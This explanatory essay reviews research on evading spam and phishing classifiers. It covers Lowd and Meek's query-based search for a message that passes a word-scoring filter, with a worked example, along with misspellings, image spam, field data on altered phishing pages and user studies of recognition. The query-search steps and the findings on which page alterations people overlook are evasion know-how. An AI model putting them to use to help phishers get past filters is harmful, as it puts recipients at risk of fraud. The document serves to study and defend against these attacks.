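The sender in the 2004 model knows the filter's scores. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, consider a sender who can only submit test messages and see whether the filter blocks them. The sender wants a message that passes and differs little more than necessary from the one they originally wanted to send. Lowd and Meek ask how many tests the sender needs to find such a message for different kinds of filter.

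If a filter adds up word scores, the sender needs one message that it blocks and one that it passes. Suppose the passing version of an advertisement differs from the blocked one by five changes, which lower the score by 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The sender doesn't know these numbers or that the score has to fall by at least 3 for the message to pass.

1. The sender undoes one change at a time and keeps it undone if the message still passes. Undoing the change worth 3 leaves a total of 5, and undoing the one worth 2 leaves 3, so both messages pass. Undoing any of the others fails. Three changes are left.
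2. The sender tries to replace two of the remaining changes with a single one. Replacing two changes worth 1 each with the change worth 3 gives a total of 4, so the message passes. Two changes are left.
3. The sender goes back to the first step and undoes the other change worth 1. The message still passes, with a single change.

In this example the sender finds the message that gets past the filter with the fewest changes. Lowd and Meek prove that if every change counts equally, this kind of search makes at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. The number of tests also stays manageable as the number of words grows. An operator therefore can't rely on secret scores to protect a simple filter if senders can test messages freely.

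Large operators make testing difficult. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's four-layer spam detection system. The first layers look for large-scale attacks, including floods of test messages, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system's response is delayed and draws on several layers, so a sender may not learn which message caused it, or even that a model was involved.

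The number of queries also doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest where teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last of the top four teams to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first of the four. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A real phisher who is short of time might prefer the third-place team's method. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none of those costs included people's work.

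### Misspelt words and pictures of text

A common way to get past a filter is to misspell the words it associates with spam. A filter that scores whole words may have no score for "m0rtgage" because that spelling was not in its training data, but a person can still read it. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley (2006) built a filter to counter this attack, using inexact string matching to recognise text that is similar but not identical to text in the training data.

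A simple version of the idea splits each word into overlapping groups of four characters. "Mortgage" gives mort, ortg, rtga, tgag and gage. "M0rtgage" still has the last three, so a filter that scores these groups keeps much of its evidence. If the filter also accepts groups that differ by one character, all five match. The sender can respond by changing more letters, but each change makes the word harder to read.

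Gilmer and colleagues praise this work because it started from an attack that was common in real email. They accept that the filter would still make mistakes in the worst case, and note that years later nobody had built a perfect one. Here they judge a defence by whether it makes a common attack less effective, which is an easier standard to meet than resisting every message a spammer could write.

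A limit on changed words doesn't cover image spam, because the spammer puts the advertisement in a new picture instead of changing words. The defender can use software that reads text in pictures, but the spammer can then distort the letters as long as people can still read them.

Spam filtering is a repeated game, so the defender doesn't have to anticipate every trick. Gilmer and colleagues borrow a distinction from Biggio, Fumera and Roli between reactive defences, which adapt to current attacks, and proactive ones, which anticipate them. A reactive defence can work well against spam because spammers need to reach many people. If a spammer sends a million copies of a picture and the filter learns to recognise it after 10,000 deliveries, 99% of the copies never arrive.

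The spammer therefore needs many different messages. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common feature, not computing an adversarial example. A reactive defence is less useful against a phisher who writes a single message to the head of a company's accounts department, since the filter may never receive another like it.

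### What real phishers seem to do

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks that used adversarial examples or gradients, and found none. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

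Two researchers examined 100 of the pages and tried to work out how each had confused the detector. A page could have more than one feature.

| Feature of the page | Pages out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Background patterns | 8 |

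None of these changes requires knowledge of machine learning, and phishers have used such techniques for decades. The researchers had to guess why the phishers made them, though. A phisher may have blurred a logo to confuse a detector, or may have copied a small picture badly. In the second case, the page isn't an adversarial example even under the broad definition, because nobody designed it to make a model err.

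The evidence that attackers don't compute gradients is also limited. It comes from one database and one company, and a victim usually can't tell how an attacker chose a change. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their finding to argue that gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion detection systems, but adds no new evidence about what attackers do.

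A phisher has little reason to compute gradients if easier methods work. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested 12 attacks on detectors of phishing pages. The realistic attacks that took little effort made the detectors 3% to 10% worse, though some detectors showed no significant loss against the most realistic attacks. A loss of a few per cent is small, but it may still be worthwhile to a phisher if causing it takes almost no effort. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise concludes that unsophisticated attacks are more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against.

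### What people notice on altered phishing pages

Getting past the detector is only half of the phisher's task. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether people still believe the pages that do. They first trained a detector on 80% of a collection of 30,000 pages, half of them phishing. On the remaining pages it caught 98% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of the legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept pages that got past the detector:

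- a row of small images at the bottom of the page
- typing errors in the text
- a password box that shows the password as the user types it
- a new background image

The researchers recruited 470 people in the United States through Prolific and divided them into two groups of 235. Everyone saw screenshots of 15 pages, each showing a different well-known brand, and seven of the pages were legitimate. For the first group, the other eight were unaltered phishing pages. For the second group, four of the eight each had a different one of the four alterations, and the other four were real phishing pages from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had studied. Participants rated each page from 1 (definitely phishing) to 6 (definitely legitimate) and could explain what had influenced them.

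| Phishing pages | Share of the time people recognised them |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 51% |
| With typing errors | 85% |
| With extra images, a visible password or a new background | 50% to 56%, depending on the change |
| Real pages that had confused the commercial detector | 63% |

The two groups wrongly flagged 14% and 12% of the legitimate pages, so they were about equally suspicious and their recognition rates can reasonably be compared. Of the four alterations, only the typing errors made a large and statistically significant difference, even though a new background changes far more of the screen than a few letters do. Ranking the alterations by the number of changed pixels, as a pixel limit does, would have put them in the wrong order.

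A misspelling that suits a spammer can harm a phisher. Readers of an advertisement only have to understand the word, but many people take an error on a bank's login page as a sign of fraud.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the other alterations had no effect. There were only 15 pages of each kind, and each participant saw one of them. The estimate for the new background is compatible with a recognition rate from about 42% to 56%.

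The comments show that people often recognised a page as phishing without noticing what the researchers had changed. Of the 93 usable comments on pages with typing errors, 69 mentioned the errors. Only 8 of 61 comments mentioned the extra images, 11 of 137 the visible password and 3 of 89 the new background. Many of the other comments objected to something the researchers had not changed, such as a login request that seemed out of place. A study that recorded only whether people flagged the page would have attributed some of this suspicion to the alteration.

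The real phishing pages were easier to recognise than the unaltered ones, but the phishers' changes may not be the reason. The phishers may have made worse pages to begin with, and the researchers had no versions of those pages without the changes to compare. The real phishing pages also covered only eight of the 15 brands.

Adding typing errors to a phishing page can help a phisher, because the detector stops nearly all unaltered pages. An unaltered page gets past the detector about 2% of the time and then deceives people 49% of the time, so the attack succeeds about 0.02 × 0.49 ≈ 1% of the time. A page with typing errors deceives people only 15% of the time, but it still succeeds more often than the unaltered page if it gets past the detector more than about 6.5% of the time. A page with a new background, or another alteration that people overlook, needs to get past the detector only slightly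 more than 2% of the time to do better than the unaltered page.

A detector's owner can let fewer phishing pages through by blocking more doubtful pages, but this also blocks more legitimate ones. At the research detector's false-alarm rate of 4%, someone who visited 50 legitimate pages a day would have about two blocked. Draganovic and colleagues report that companies tune their detectors to avoid such errors, which lets many phishing pages through and leaves recipients to judge them.

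### Recipients who don't expect phishing

Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, so their recognition rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The screenshots also left out the page's web address, which might have helped people, and participants couldn't click on anything.

Draganovic and colleagues had earlier tested people without a warning. They advertised a "Website Content Perception Survey" on social media and received 126 responses, mostly from German-speaking countries. Participants saw 18 real phishing pages that had got past part of the commercial detector, and two legitimate pages. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each page belonged to a popular brand. The phishing pages received an average rating of about 4, and the first five averaged around 4.5.

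These ratings suggest that the pages looked convincing, but agreeing that a page belongs to a brand is easier than trusting it with a password. The results are also hard to interpret because the researchers showed the most convincing pages first, so that people wouldn't become suspicious early. People who worked with computers or took a strong interest in them rated the first pages similarly to other people, but became more sceptical in the second half. This may have been because the later pages were less convincing, because they had grown suspicious, or both. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by showing pages in random order.

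Both studies report that knowing a brand well didn't help. In the unwarned study, people who knew the brand agreed more readily that the phishing page was genuine. This may partly reflect the question, since someone who has never heard of a company has less reason to agree that its brand is popular. In the later study, which gives better evidence, people who visited a brand's site at least sometimes had about 16% lower odds of judging its page correctly, which would reduce a recognition rate of 51% to about 47%. One participant called a fake Wells Fargo page "legitimately legit" and mentioned having just checked an account there. But the analysis combined phishing and legitimate pages, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the phishing pages.

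The pages in these studies are also from 2022 or earlier, before language models that write fluent text were widely available. A phisher who uses one can avoid accidental spelling and grammar mistakes, which were among the most common reasons people gave for suspecting a page. People may therefore recognize newer phishing pages less often than they recognized the poorly written pages in these studies.

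Recipients catch some attacks that every filter misses. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) draws on messages that had got past the security systems of five companies and that employees reported over ten months. The collection contains only messages that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many deceived everyone who received them. It probably also underrepresents phishers who write to one person at a time, because when a message goes to a thousand employees, any one of them might report it.
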